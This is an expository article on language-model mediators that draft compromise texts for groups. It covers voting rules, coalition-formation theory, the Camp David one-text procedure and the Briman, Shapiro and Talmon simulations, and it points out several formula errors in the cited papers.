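# Language models that propose compromises in group decisions

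## What it takes to propose a compromise

A language-model mediator is a program that takes in what the members of a group want and drafts a text that enough of them might accept. The text can be a shared statement, a clause of a constitution or a whole coalition agreement, and it can be as short as one sentence. Suppose five members of a housing cooperative must agree on a sentence about their common room. The current rule keeps the room open, with music, until eight in the evening. Ada and Bram want it open until midnight, Chloe until half past eleven and Dan until half past nine. Eva, who sleeps on the other side of the wall, wants it to close at six.

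The eight o'clock rule is the status quo, which stays in force if the five adopt nothing else. A member's ideal point is the hour she likes best. In *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020), a mathematical study of how groups unite behind a proposal, a member approves a proposal when it is closer to her ideal point than the status quo is. With v for the ideal point, x for the proposal, r for the status quo and ρ for distance, the condition is ρ(v, x) < ρ(v, r). Dan's ideal point is half past nine, so he accepts half past ten, which is an hour away, because eight o'clock is an hour and a half away. He rejects midnight, which is two and a half hours away. Dan need not like half past ten best or compare it with anything except the status quo, so the test suits situations with far too many possible texts for anyone to rank.

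A coalition is a set of members who currently support the same proposal. Ada, Bram and Chloe all accept midnight, so they can form a coalition of three behind it. Whether three are enough depends on the group's threshold. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) treats this threshold as an adjustable fraction, which can be a majority, a supermajority or full consensus. Three out of five is a majority. Half past ten is acceptable to Dan as well, and four out of five is enough for a two-thirds supermajority. Full consensus looks hopeless, since Eva prefers eight o'clock to anything later.

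Agreement looks hopeless only if the proposal is limited to a closing time. If the music is what keeps Eva awake, a mediator can propose that the room close at ten and the music stop at seven. Eva would put up with two more hours of conversation than she does now, but gain an hour without music. The other four would lose that hour of music and get a later closing time. If all five prefer this to the present rule, the proposal passes unanimously. Averaging their preferred hours would have given a closing time of 10:12, which Eva would have rejected.

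### Compromise, common ground, summary and majority decision

*Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* (Gutmann and Thompson, 2013) defines a compromise as an agreement in which each side sacrifices something it values and all sides end up better off than under the status quo. The sentence about ten o'clock and the music is a compromise in this sense. The paper's example is the US Tax Reform Act of 1986. Liberals wanted to close loopholes that favoured the wealthy, and conservatives wanted to cut the top marginal rates. The act did both, so the disagreement remained in its text, and each side accepted a provision that went against its principles.

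Common ground is what the members already share. In the cooperative, a statement of it might read, "The common room is a place to meet, and nobody should lose sleep over it." All five could sign that without giving anything up, and the room would still close at eight. Gutmann and Thompson think politicians overrate such agreements. Nearly everyone agrees that the tax system needs reform, for example, but the agreement breaks down once somebody has to write the provisions. They do see one attraction in common ground, which is that nobody has to concede a principle. But high approval for a text does not show that a mediator has settled anything. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a system built to win endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements with little substance.

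A summary reports opinions without trying to reconcile them, as in "Two members want midnight, one half past eleven, one half past nine, and one wants six because of the noise." It can be accurate without anyone accepting anything. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, would keep machine-made syntheses in roughly this role. They see these syntheses as a compass that helps a group discover where it agrees and where it cannot, and they warn against making the output binding.

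The winners of a majority vote don't have to concede anything. If "The room closes at midnight" passes by three votes to two, Dan and Eva, who voted against it, end up worse off than they are now.

### How a program drafts a text and compares two texts

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a special token that ends the draft. If the opening words contain the five members' wishes and a request for a house rule, the likely continuations are house rules. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) represents the possible drafts as a tree that branches at every token. With three options at each of four steps, there are already 81 drafts. Programs usually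 pick with some randomness among the likelier tokens, so sending the same request ten times produces ten somewhat different drafts, which a mediator can then compare. But a draft can be probable just because it resembles other house rules, so Eva may reject all ten.

To compare a draft with a wish, a program needs to measure how far apart the two texts are in meaning. Programs usually do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain the idea with the word "ongchoi" in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. Someone who doesn't know the word but sees it sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach is, will guess that it names a leafy green. Embedding programs use the same regularity. Training adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts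 have similar lists. Other programs produce one list for a whole sentence. The encoder that Briman and colleagues use represents each sentence with 512 numbers.

Each list marks the tip of an arrow that starts at zero, in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Two texts count as similar when their arrows point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine of the angle θ between the arrows measures this. To find it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

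cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. In an example with word counts from Wikipedia, Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

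Briman and colleagues turn the cosine into a distance:

d = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

This is 0 for identical directions, about 1.41 at a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. The two short lists above are √0.08, or about 0.28, apart. (The formula is the same as 2 sin(θ/2). A footnote in the paper has √2 in place of the first 2, which must be a slip, because the distance could then never reach 2.)

Two texts can be close in an embedding because they share a topic or because they share an opinion. Jurafsky and Martin report that the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" are either other fictional schools or words from the same story with different meanings, such as "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", depending on how much surrounding text the training takes into account. An embedding may well place "The room closes at ten" and "The room must not close at ten" side by side because they share nearly all their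 words, even though they express opposing positions. Briman and colleagues therefore state as an assumption that people prefer texts closer to their ideal, and add that this may not hold in every domain.

### Generate, estimate, choose

Any system that proposes compromises must generate candidate texts, estimate who would accept them, and choose one. Tessler and colleagues divide the Habermas Machine, a mediator trained on people's votes, into these three parts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates requests for a new text from questions about which texts a person prefers. Revel and Pénigaud point out that recent systems use language models both to write the group statements and to predict how each participant would rate them.

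A fault in any of these jobs can spoil the outcome. If every candidate has the room closing at eleven or later, no method of choosing can produce the sentence about ten o'clock and the music. Blair and Larson criticise earlier systems because a model that writes the list of options has a good deal of power over the agenda, even when a fair vote follows. Estimates can also be faulty, since a program may predict preferences less accurately for people who do not write standard English. Tessler and colleagues compare this to giving some voters a confusing ballot in an election.

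Even with good candidates and perfect estimates, the result depends on the rule for choosing. The table gives invented scores for three drafts, from 0 (intolerable) to 10 (ideal).

| Draft | Ada | Bram | Chloe | Dan | Eva | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes at midnight | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Closes at half past ten | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 36 | 3 |
| Closes at ten, music stops at seven | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 29 | 5 |

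Half past ten has the highest total because four members like it a good deal, and their satisfaction outweighs Eva's 3. The egalitarian welfare of a text X is the satisfaction of the least satisfied member, min Uᵢ(X), where Uᵢ(X) is member i's satisfaction with X. The draft with the music clause wins by this measure, although its total is the lowest.

Both calculations assume that Ada's 9 and Eva's 3 are on the same scale, which Tessler and colleagues call questionable. Nobody can check that two people mean the same thing by a 9. People can also gain by exaggerating their scores. If Ada and Bram each lower half past ten from 9 to 6, that draft's total drops to 30 and midnight wins with 31, though neither has changed how they rank the drafts, which is all a ranked vote uses.

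The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method for its ranked votes, first on predicted rankings and then on the participants' own. Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997 and describes it in full in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018). By his count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members used it as of October 2026. The method starts by comparing the options in pairs. In the table, Ada, Bram and Chloe rank midnight above both other drafts, so midnight wins each comparison by three to two, and the method selects it.

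The harder case is a circle, in which every draft loses to some other draft. Suppose nine people rank drafts P, Q and R. Four rank them P, Q, R; two rank them Q, R, P; and three rank them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q by 7 to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and each chain is as strong as its weakest link. P beats Q directly with 7 votes. The chain from Q through R to P has links of 6 and 5, so its strength is only 5, and P ranks above Q. The chain from P through Q to R has links of 7 and 6, so its strength is 6. R's direct win over P has a strength of only 5, so P also ranks above R and wins.

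Under this method, adding copies of a draft that every voter ranks alongside the original does not help or hurt the other drafts, which is useful when a program generates dozens of them. But the method is majoritarian. In the cooperative, it picks midnight, which Eva scores at 0 and Dan likes less than the current rule. For this reason, Chooi and colleagues doubt that it is suited to finding common ground. They argue for the proportional veto core, a criterion that lets a minority block texts in proportion to its size.

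### Measures of acceptability

The scores in the table were assumed. A working system has to measure or estimate them, and so does a researcher evaluating the system's texts. Votes by people record approval directly. The other measures in use are proxies, and their value depends on how well they match what people would say if asked.

- **Embedding distance:** Briman and colleagues count a text as more acceptable the closer its embedding lies to that of a member's ideal text.
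- **Predicted ranking:** in the Habermas Machine, a personalised reward model predicts from each person's written opinion how that person would order the candidates.
- **Text likelihood:** Blair and Larson compute how probable a statement would be if a language model were writing from a given member's opinion; they find the correlation with people's actual ratings still somewhat low.
- **Comparison with a historical agreement:** Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, check the provisions of a simulated Flemish coalition agreement against the one that the real parties adopted in 2019.
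- **A model as judge:** in PoliCon, a benchmark that Van Mulders and colleagues describe as built on 2,225 European Parliament records, a language model scores the drafted resolutions.
- **Votes by real people:** participants in the Habermas Machine experiments ranked the candidate statements themselves, after the program had predicted how they would.

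## Models of mediated compromise before language models

Human mediators also write drafts and try them out on the people concerned. *Getting to Yes*, a negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton, describes one way to do this, called the one-text procedure. The mediator writes a rough draft and asks each party what is wrong with it, without asking anyone to accept it or make concessions. She revises the draft and collects criticism again until she can't improve it. She asks the parties to accept or reject only the final version. In the housing cooperative, Eva could respond to a draft with a ten o'clock closing time by complaining about the music, which a mediator who had asked only for her preferred hour would not have heard about.

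### Camp David, 1978

Fisher's main example is the summit at Camp David in September 1978, where US President Jimmy Carter mediated between President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel. Fisher was involved himself, and *Roger Fisher* (2013), a tribute in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits his interventions and advice with helping the talks along. Fisher counts some 23 drafts in thirteen days. Hermann Eilts, then the US ambassador to Egypt, remembers 18 in an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories. Eilts was counting drafts of only one of the two agreements, the framework for the wider Middle East, which may explain the difference.

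Sadat and Begin met with Carter on 6 and 7 September, and the meetings went badly. From then on, Eilts recalls, the Americans negotiated with each delegation separately. According to the State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, they gave the Israelis a draft on 10 September, listened to objections until three in the morning and changed some of the text. Carter took Sadat through the revised version later that morning. The Egyptian delegation saw it as a retreat from earlier American positions and sent back written comments. On 13 September Carter spent most of the day redrafting with one adviser from each side, and changes continued until a few hours before the signing on 17 September. One surviving American draft, Saunders's *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, already contains the words that Sadat and Begin "have agreed", with a blank for the summit's closing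 date.

On the last day, a letter about Jerusalem nearly ended the talks. Carter had promised Sadat that the United States would put its view of the city's status on record, and Begin was furious when he learned what the letter said. The Americans rewrote it to refer to two earlier US statements at the United Nations without repeating them. Both leaders accepted the new version, although the American position had not changed.

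Eilts is less happy with what redrafting did to the Middle East framework. With each version, he says, the text became more ambiguous, until nobody was sure what "autonomy" for the Palestinians meant. Egypt took it to lead to self-determination, and Israel took it to mean something far more restricted. The other agreement, on Sinai, was reasonably explicit and led to the peace treaty of 1979. Sadat and Begin signed both, so their signatures alone would not tell anyone which text had settled something. (Accounts of why the wording changed rest largely on memoirs and interviews, because the official record has large gaps, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit explains.)

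### A mediator that changes one clause at a time

The one-text procedure is simple enough to simulate. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, did so with two programs as the parties and a third as the mediator. Their contract has 100 possible clauses, each of which is either in or out, so there are about 10³⁰ possible contracts. A party's satisfaction with a contract is

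U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

where Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 if it isn't. Hᵢⱼ is a random number between −1 and 1, which stands for what the party gains or loses from having clauses i and j together. The worth of a clause therefore depends on the rest of the contract, just as the worth of a couch depends on the chair it has to match.

The mediator starts with a random contract and flips one randomly chosen clause. If both parties vote for the new version, it becomes the basis for the next flip. Otherwise the mediator returns to the last version that both accepted and flips another clause. Klein, Faratin and colleagues report in a companion article, *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), that a run lasts 2,500 proposals.

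Klein and colleagues call a party a hill-climber if it accepts a draft only when it likes the draft better than the last accepted one. Two hill-climbers soon get stuck, and the housing cooperative example shows why. The compromise there made two changes, closing at ten and stopping the music at seven. If the mediator proposes only the later closing time, with music until ten, Eva votes no. If it proposes only the earlier end to the music, the other four vote no. The mediator can reach the package that all five prefer only if somebody temporarily accepts a rule they like less.

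An annealer does put up with worse drafts for a while. It accepts a draft that lowers its satisfaction by ΔU with probability

P(accept) = min(1, e^(−ΔU/T))

where T, the "temperature", starts high and falls during the negotiation. At a temperature of 10, the annealer accepts a loss of 5 about 61% of the time. At a temperature of 1 it accepts the same loss less than 1% of the time, so by the end it behaves like a hill-climber. (*Negotiating Complex Contracts* has max in place of min, a misprint that would make the party accept everything.)

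Annealing is risky if the other party doesn't do it too. Suppose Eva agrees to the later closing time, expecting the music clause to follow. The others can take the extra hours and then vote against the music clause. In the simulation, a hill-climber facing an annealer got 99% of what its own ideal contract would have given it, while the annealer got 51%. The parties face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by hill-climbing whatever the other does, but two hill-climbers do worse than two annealers.

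| Procedure | Parties | First party | Second party | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must accept | Two hill-climbers | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Both must accept | Hill-climber and annealer | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Both must accept | Two annealers | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Mediator anneals | Both truthful | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Mediator anneals | Exaggerator and truthful party | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
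| Mediator anneals | Both exaggerate | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mediator anneals, overrides balanced | Both truthful | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Mediator anneals, overrides balanced | Exaggerator and truthful party | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mediator anneals, overrides balanced | Both exaggerate | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The joint result is the two parties' total satisfaction relative to the best total that Klein and colleagues could find. They first tried to protect the annealers by having them watch how often the other side accepts and switch to hill-climbing if they are being exploited. But the difference in acceptance rates shows only after several hundred proposals, which is too late because 40 to 60% of the final total is already fixed after the first 100.

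Letting the mediator do the annealing worked. The parties remain hill-climbers, but they mark each vote as strong or weak. The mediator counts a strong yes as 1, a weak yes as 0, a weak no as −1 and a strong no as −2, and keeps a draft if the sum is zero or more, so one party's strong yes can override the other's weak no. Early in the run, the mediator sometimes keeps a draft with a negative sum. The method brought the joint result to 99% of the best, but it also gave each party a reason to mark every vote as strong.

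Klein and colleagues dealt with the exaggeration by never letting one party get more than three overrides ahead of the other. A party that exaggerates then uses up its overrides on clauses it hardly cares about, while a truthful party saves them for the clauses that matter to it. Under this rule, a party does better by telling the truth, whatever the other party does.

The parties in these runs have random preferences, and only pairs of clauses interact, which Klein and colleagues admit makes good contracts relatively easy to find. They also point out that a mediator allowed to ignore votes could favour one side. Their version without a mediator, in which the parties propose changes themselves and roll dice, does equally well with about 200 proposals. That is still about ten times the number of drafts written at Camp David by people who understood the clauses.

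### Coalitions that follow, merge or compromise

Two parties can refuse to settle until both are content, but in a larger group some members will usually object to any text, and a proposal needs enough support to replace the status quo. Elkind and colleagues model how proposals gain that support. They represent members and proposals as points in a metric space, which is a set of points with a distance between any two of them. The distance is zero only from a point to itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than the total distance through a third point. As before, a member approves a proposal if it is closer to her ideal point than the status quo is.

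At any moment each member belongs to one coalition and supports its proposal. She would rather be in a large coalition than a small one, provided she approves what it stands for, and she looks only one step ahead. She is also honest about what she approves. Coalitions can then change in several ways:

- A single member can move to another coalition that is at least as large as her own.
- A whole coalition can follow another one by adopting its proposal.
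- Two coalitions can merge behind a new proposal that all their members approve.
- Two coalitions can compromise. Everyone in them who approves a new proposal joins a coalition behind it, and the dissenters stay behind with their old proposals. The new coalition has to be larger than either of the old ones.

The process succeeds if it ends with a coalition of everyone who approves the most widely approved proposal.

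One of the paper's examples places the options on a line, and they can be read as closing times. A cooperative of ten closes its common room at 8 p.m. Three members want 7 p.m., three want 9 p.m. and four want 1 a.m., and each group starts as a coalition behind its own wish. The four who want 1 a.m. approve 9 p.m., because it is four hours from their ideal and 8 p.m. is five. But none of them will join the 9 p.m. coalition alone, since it has three members and theirs has four. The 9 p.m. group doesn't approve 1 a.m., and the 7 p.m. group approves neither, so nobody moves if members can only move one at a time. If the 1 a.m. group follows as a block, 9 p.m. has seven supporters out of ten, the most any closing time can get. Elkind and colleagues prove that, on a line, following as a block is always enough to reach a proposal with the most possible support.

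Following can fail when proposals also differ in a second dimension, such as the volume of the music. For example, two members want the room to close three hours later with quieter music, and two others want it to close three hours later with louder music. Neither pair approves the other's proposal, but all four approve closing three hours later at the current volume, so they can merge. They can't merge if the first pair has an ally who wants only quieter music and the second has an ally who wants only louder music. A merger needs everyone's approval, and the allies, who supported the original proposals because of the volume, gain nothing from the new one. The two pairs can still compromise by leaving the allies behind, which creates a coalition of four from two coalitions of three.

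The table gives the moves that always lead to the most supported proposal, whatever coalitions the members start from.

| Space of proposals | Single moves | Follow | Merge | Two-coalition compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree branching out from the status quo | no | no | yes | yes |
| Euclidean space, two or more dimensions | no | no | no | yes |
| Yes-or-no answers on three or more issues | no | no | no | no |

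Euclidean space is ordinary space with straight-line distances, in any number of dimensions. If the members there keep making compromises between two coalitions until no more are possible, they are guaranteed to end at a proposal with the most support. This guarantee requires every point in the space to be available as a proposal.

However, that proposal may change very little. With the status quo at zero, a member with ideal point v approves a proposal p exactly when ‖p‖² < 2⟨v, p⟩, where ⟨v, p⟩ is the sum of products that also appears in the cosine formula. Moving p towards the status quo shrinks the left side faster than the right, so the proposal keeps all its supporters. Closing at ten past eight would win the same seven votes as closing at nine. A mediator that seeks only the widest approval therefore has no reason to prefer the larger change. This resembles the problem of bland statements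 that Tessler and colleagues worry about.

### Yes-or-no issues

Many group decisions consist of separate yes-or-no questions. Elkind and colleagues represent a position on these questions as a string of ones and zeros, and measure the distance between two positions by the number of questions on which they differ. The set of all such strings is called a hypercube. Compromises between two coalitions can get stuck in a hypercube with only three questions and five members.

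Suppose five members are deciding whether to buy a sofa, a coffee machine and a television, and the status quo is to buy nothing. The first member wants only the sofa, the second only the coffee machine, the third the sofa and the coffee machine, the fourth only the television, and the fifth the sofa and the television. The first member forms a coalition alone in support of the sofa, the second and third form one for the coffee machine, and the fourth and fifth form one for the television. The first, third and fifth members could all support buying only the sofa, but they belong to different coalitions. Any two coalitions contain only two of these members, who would form a coalition no larger than the largest existing ones, so all three coalitions have to negotiate at once.

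The problem arises because there are no intermediate proposals. If the cooperative could rent each item for half the year, and straight-line distance still described what people want, this plan would lie about 0.87 from every member's ideal. The status quo is at least 1 away from each ideal, so all five members would approve the plan. They could reach it by merging two coalitions at a time, with the coffee machine and television coalitions joining first and the sofa's lone supporter joining them afterward. Whether small negotiations are enough for a group therefore depends partly on whether someone can think of intermediate proposals.

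Elkind and colleagues show that with d yes-or-no questions, a guarantee requires compromises among at least d coalitions. The exact number is three coalitions for three questions and five coalitions for four questions. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022) prove in *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* that this number grows exponentially with the number of questions. By their formula, some cases with 109 questions require 494 coalitions to negotiate at the same time.

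### What no mediator can promise

Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg show that skipping the coalitions and computing the best proposal directly is NP-hard in both kinds of space, even for a mediator who knows every ideal point. No known method for such problems stays fast as the cases grow, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. With yes-or-no questions, even telling whether any proposal would please everyone is hard. In Euclidean space this question is easy, because the mediator only needs to find a direction in which everyone wants to move at least a little.

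Finding just the next compromise is also hard. For yes-or-no questions, one can search for a unanimous proposal by starting with one member and her ideal proposal, then adding the others one at a time and looking for a compromise between each newcomer and the coalition so far. Each compromise must have more supporters than that coalition has members, so it exists only if the newcomer and the whole coalition support it. A fast method for finding compromises would therefore also find unanimous proposals quickly.

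These results concern the worst case, and small cases are manageable. With ten yes-or-no questions, a program can check all 1,023 alternatives to the status quo. In Euclidean space it can check every subset of the members, which means 32 easy calculations for a group of five but about 10¹⁵ for a group of fifty. A shortcut exists for spaces with few dimensions, but the sentence encoder that Briman and colleagues use has 512. So a mediator for a large group, whether human or machine, can find a good proposal and ask people whether they approve it, but it generally can't guarantee that there isn't a better one. If it finds no compromise, one may still exist.

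The number of steps matters too. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg prove that n members can make at most 2ⁿ two-coalition compromises before the process stops. The earlier limit was nⁿ, so for ten members the maximum falls from ten billion to 1,024. For the proof they give each arrangement of coalitions a score:

φ = −(number of coalitions) + Σ 2^(size of each coalition)

Two coalitions of three score −2 + 8 + 8 = 14. After the compromise about closing times and volume, one coalition of four and two members on their own score −3 + 16 + 2 + 2 = 17. Every compromise raises the score by at least 1, because a coalition with one more member counts double. The score can't exceed 2ⁿ − 1.

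An unlucky order of steps can still make the process extremely long. In the slow cases that Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg construct, two coalitions of five turn into one of six and two of two, so most steps undo much of the earlier work. For n members, the number of steps grows at least in proportion to 2^(√n/2), which is about 10¹⁵ for ten thousand members. In Euclidean space, a well-chosen order needs at most n² + 1 steps, or about 100 million for the same group. A mediator who picks the order can therefore save the members a lot of time, though this also gives her power over the agenda. The process is hardest when only two coalitions remain and neither can absorb the other or win over one of its members, because somebody then has to find a text that splits both coalitions in the right place.

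Elkind and colleagues expect a member or an outside mediator to propose the compromise, but they don't say how anyone would find it. They note that their guarantee for Euclidean space depends on people who can "spell out nuanced compromise proposals". The mediator in Klein and colleagues' model does produce proposals, but only by switching clauses that somebody has already written. In a real group, a point halfway between two house rules is useless until someone puts it into words. At the end of *United for Change*, Elkind and colleagues suggest a bot that would propose compromises on online deliberation platforms such as Polis and LiquidFeedback. Two of them, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon, later worked with Briman to use a language model for this.

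## A language model that proposes merged sentences to coalitions

Briman and colleagues take the coalitions and the status quo from Elkind and colleagues and add the missing part, a mediator that generates the proposals. They want it to help large groups write a shared text, such as the constitution of a decentralised autonomous organisation (an online organisation whose members govern it by vote). The method needs only distances between proposals, so they test it on a map as well as on sentences.

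At the start every member is a coalition of one, and her proposal is her ideal point or something close to it. A round then has four steps:

1. The mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise to them.
2. The members of these two coalitions vote on it.
3. Those who vote yes form a new coalition behind the compromise, and the others keep their old proposals.
4. If one coalition now contains a large enough share of the whole group, the process stops.

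In the simulations the required share is half, so five members out of ten are enough.

### Picking two coalitions and a point between them

The mediator first finds the centre of all the current proposals, giving each proposal a weight equal to the number of its supporters. It then gives each coalition i a score

Sᵢ = e^(α d′ᵢ)

where d′ᵢ is the distance of the coalition's proposal from the centre, divided by the distance of the farthest one. A coalition's chance of being picked is proportional to its score. The parameter α lies between −1 and 1. Positive values favour outlying coalitions, negative values favour central ones, and at 0 all coalitions have the same chance. Even at the extremes the preference is mild. With α = 1, the farthest coalition is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one right at the centre. As its partner, the mediator takes whichever coalition is nearest to it.

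In the cooperative of ten from the previous section, this choice affects which coalitions the mediator is likely to bring together. The common room closes at 8 p.m., and three members want 7 p.m., three want 9 p.m. and four want 1 a.m. The average wish is 10 p.m. Suppose members with the same wish have already formed coalitions. The 7 p.m. and 9 p.m. coalitions are each other's nearest neighbours, so the mediator brings 9 p.m. and 1 a.m. together only if it picks the 1 a.m. coalition first. The chance of that is 40% with α = 1, 33% with α = 0 and 25% with α = −1. Pairing 7 p.m. with 9 p.m. would change nothing, because the midpoint is the current closing time.

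For two coalitions with n₁ and n₂ members behind the proposals p₁ and p₂, Briman and colleagues define the compromise as the point x that minimises

(n₁ d(p₁, x) + n₂ d(p₂, x)) / (n₁ + n₂)

In Euclidean space, the minimum is the larger coalition's own proposal, because every step away from it adds more to one term than it takes off the other. (If the coalitions are equally large, every point between their proposals does equally well.) They are therefore wrong to add that the minimum is the ordinary weighted average. For the 9 p.m. and 1 a.m. coalitions, the formula gives 1.71 at 1 a.m. and 1.96 at the weighted average, 11:17 p.m. A mediator that followed the formula would always propose 1 a.m., and the three members who want 9 p.m. would always turn it down.

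The weighted average instead minimises the sum of the squared distances, which is 3.92 at 11:17 p.m. and 6.86 at 1 a.m. The text experiments use the weighted average, so the mistake doesn't affect them. The definition of the centre contains the same mistake. Taken literally, it would put the cooperative's centre at 9 p.m.

### How the members vote

In the simplest version, members vote by the same distance test as before, comparing the compromise with the status quo. Briman and colleagues drop the rule that a member moves only to a coalition at least as large as her own. A member also doesn't compare the compromise with the proposal she currently supports, which has odd consequences.

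Suppose the mediator pairs the 9 p.m. and 1 a.m. coalitions and proposes 11:17 p.m. The three early members vote no because eight o'clock is only an hour from the time they want. The four late members vote yes because 11:17 is far better for them than eight, and they form a new coalition behind it. If the mediator pairs the same two groups again, the weighted average is 10:18 p.m., and again only the four accept. The third proposal is 9:45 p.m., which is 45 minutes from nine o'clock, so all seven accept and the process stops. The late members have given up three hours and 15 minutes, and the early members 45 minutes. In the first two rounds, the late members conceded time and gained no supporters. They would have refused those proposals if they had compared each one with the proposal they already had. Briman and colleagues suggest that comparison as an extension.

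The paper's worked example has three members, A, B and C. A is 3 away from B and 5 away from C, and B and C are 2 apart. The status quo is 9 away from A, 6 from B and 8 from C. (The paper gives C's distance to the status quo twice, as 6 and as 8, but the votes show that the 6 is B's distance.) With α = 0, all three have the same chance of being picked first. If the mediator starts with B or C, it pairs those two, and if it starts with A, it pairs A with B. In the example, it pairs B and C and proposes a point that is 1 away from each. B accepts because 1 is less than 6, and C accepts because 1 is less than 8. Two out of three is a majority, so the process stops after one round.

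The mediator never asks A to vote, but she would have accepted the compromise too. She is 3 away from B, and B is 1 away from the compromise, so the compromise is at most 4 away from her, while the status quo is 9 away. If the mediator had asked her, the group would have been unanimous. Because the process stops once a majority accepts, the size of the final coalition can understate the support for its text.

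Coalition discipline is an optional rule that sets the minimum number of yes votes a proposal needs within a coalition before any member may leave. If the proposal reaches the minimum, those who voted yes leave and the others stay. If the rule requires a yes vote from every member, and members move only to larger coalitions that they prefer, the convergence results of Elkind and colleagues also apply here.

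### Testing the formula for flexible members

Real people sometimes accept a text they like a little less than the status quo, for the sake of agreement. Briman and colleagues represent this with a parameter σ, which they call altruism. A member with ideal point v accepts a proposal p with probability

- 1, if d(v, r) ≥ d(v, p)
- 2/(σ√(2π)) · e^(−d(v, p)²/(2σ²)), otherwise

where r is the status quo. With σ = 0, the second probability is 0.

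The fraction in front of the exponential caps the probability that a member accepts a proposal worse than the status quo. It equals about 0.8/σ, so in the map simulations, where σ is 10, 20 or 30, the cap is about 8%, 4% or 3%. For example, a member with σ = 10 whose status quo is 10 units from her ideal is certain to accept a proposal 9.9 units away, but her probability of accepting one 10.1 units away is less than 5%.

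A larger σ doesn't always make a member more flexible either. If a proposal is at a distance of 10 and she likes it less than the status quo, she has a 4.8% chance of accepting it when σ is 10 and a 2.5% chance when σ is 30. The larger σ makes her more likely to accept only beyond a distance of about 16. The effect is larger in the text simulations, where distances run from 0 to 2 and σ is 1 or 1.5. At a distance of 0.7, she has a 62% chance of accepting a sentence she likes less than the status quo when σ is 1, and a 48% chance when σ is 1.5.

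The expression is the density of a bell curve folded in half, not a probability. Its value depends on the unit of distance, and it can exceed 1 when σ is below about 0.8. An expression such as e^(−x²/(2σ²)), where x is how much farther the proposal is than the status quo, would start at 1 and fall more slowly for a larger σ. Any finding about altruism in these simulations is therefore specific to the density formula.

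The two versions also treat ties differently. A member rejects a proposal exactly as far away as the status quo in the simple version, but accepts it under the formula above. When the mediator pairs the 7 p.m. and 9 p.m. coalitions, it proposes eight o'clock, the rule that all six members wanted to change. Under the formula they all accept, and the process ends with a majority of six out of ten for that rule.

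### Choosing a spot on a map

In the map simulations, a group chooses a place for an event, such as a picnic, on a square map with sides of 200 units. The program places the status quo at random and scatters the ideal points either evenly or in up to four clusters. Briman and colleagues vary the number of members from 10 to 1,000 and run each combination of settings 100 times. If no coalition has reached half the group after 10,000 rounds, they count the run as a failure.

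Failures occurred only under coalition discipline with members who never accept anything worse than the status quo. But in the plane, a proposal that half the group would accept always exists. Any straight line through the status quo that misses every ideal point has at least half the members on one side, and all of them would approve a small enough step in their direction. So the failures come from the procedure. A likely cause is that when the mediator again pairs two coalitions that turned down a compromise, it proposes exactly the same one, and their members vote the same way. Without discipline, the members who like the compromise can leave their coalitions, which changes the next proposal. Altruism can also break the deadlock, since even a 1% chance of acceptance produces about a hundred acceptances in 10,000 attempts.

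In the runs with discipline that finished, the members of the winning coalition ended up about 10 units closer to their compromise on average. A higher α, which favours outlying coalitions, slightly increased the distance.

Briman and colleagues also conclude that members of larger groups end up closer to their compromise, but in their regression the distance increases by about 0.4 units with each additional member. That trend can't hold for large groups, because it would put the members of a group of 1,000 more than 450 units from their compromise, on a map whose diagonal is 283 units. The regression also explains only 18% of the variation, so it isn't safe to conclude that distance either falls or rises with group size.

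### Merging sentences about global warming

In the text simulations, proposals are sentences of at most 15 words on how to deal with global warming. The language model is a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released for developers. The groups again have between 10 and 1,000 members, and each combination of settings gets 50 runs.

The program first prompts GPT-3.5 to write as many different sentences on the topic as there are members. Each sentence is one member's wish and becomes that member's ideal point. In some runs GPT-3.5 also rephrases each wish, and the member starts from the rephrased version. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder turns every sentence into 512 numbers, and the mediator picks two coalitions as it does on the map.

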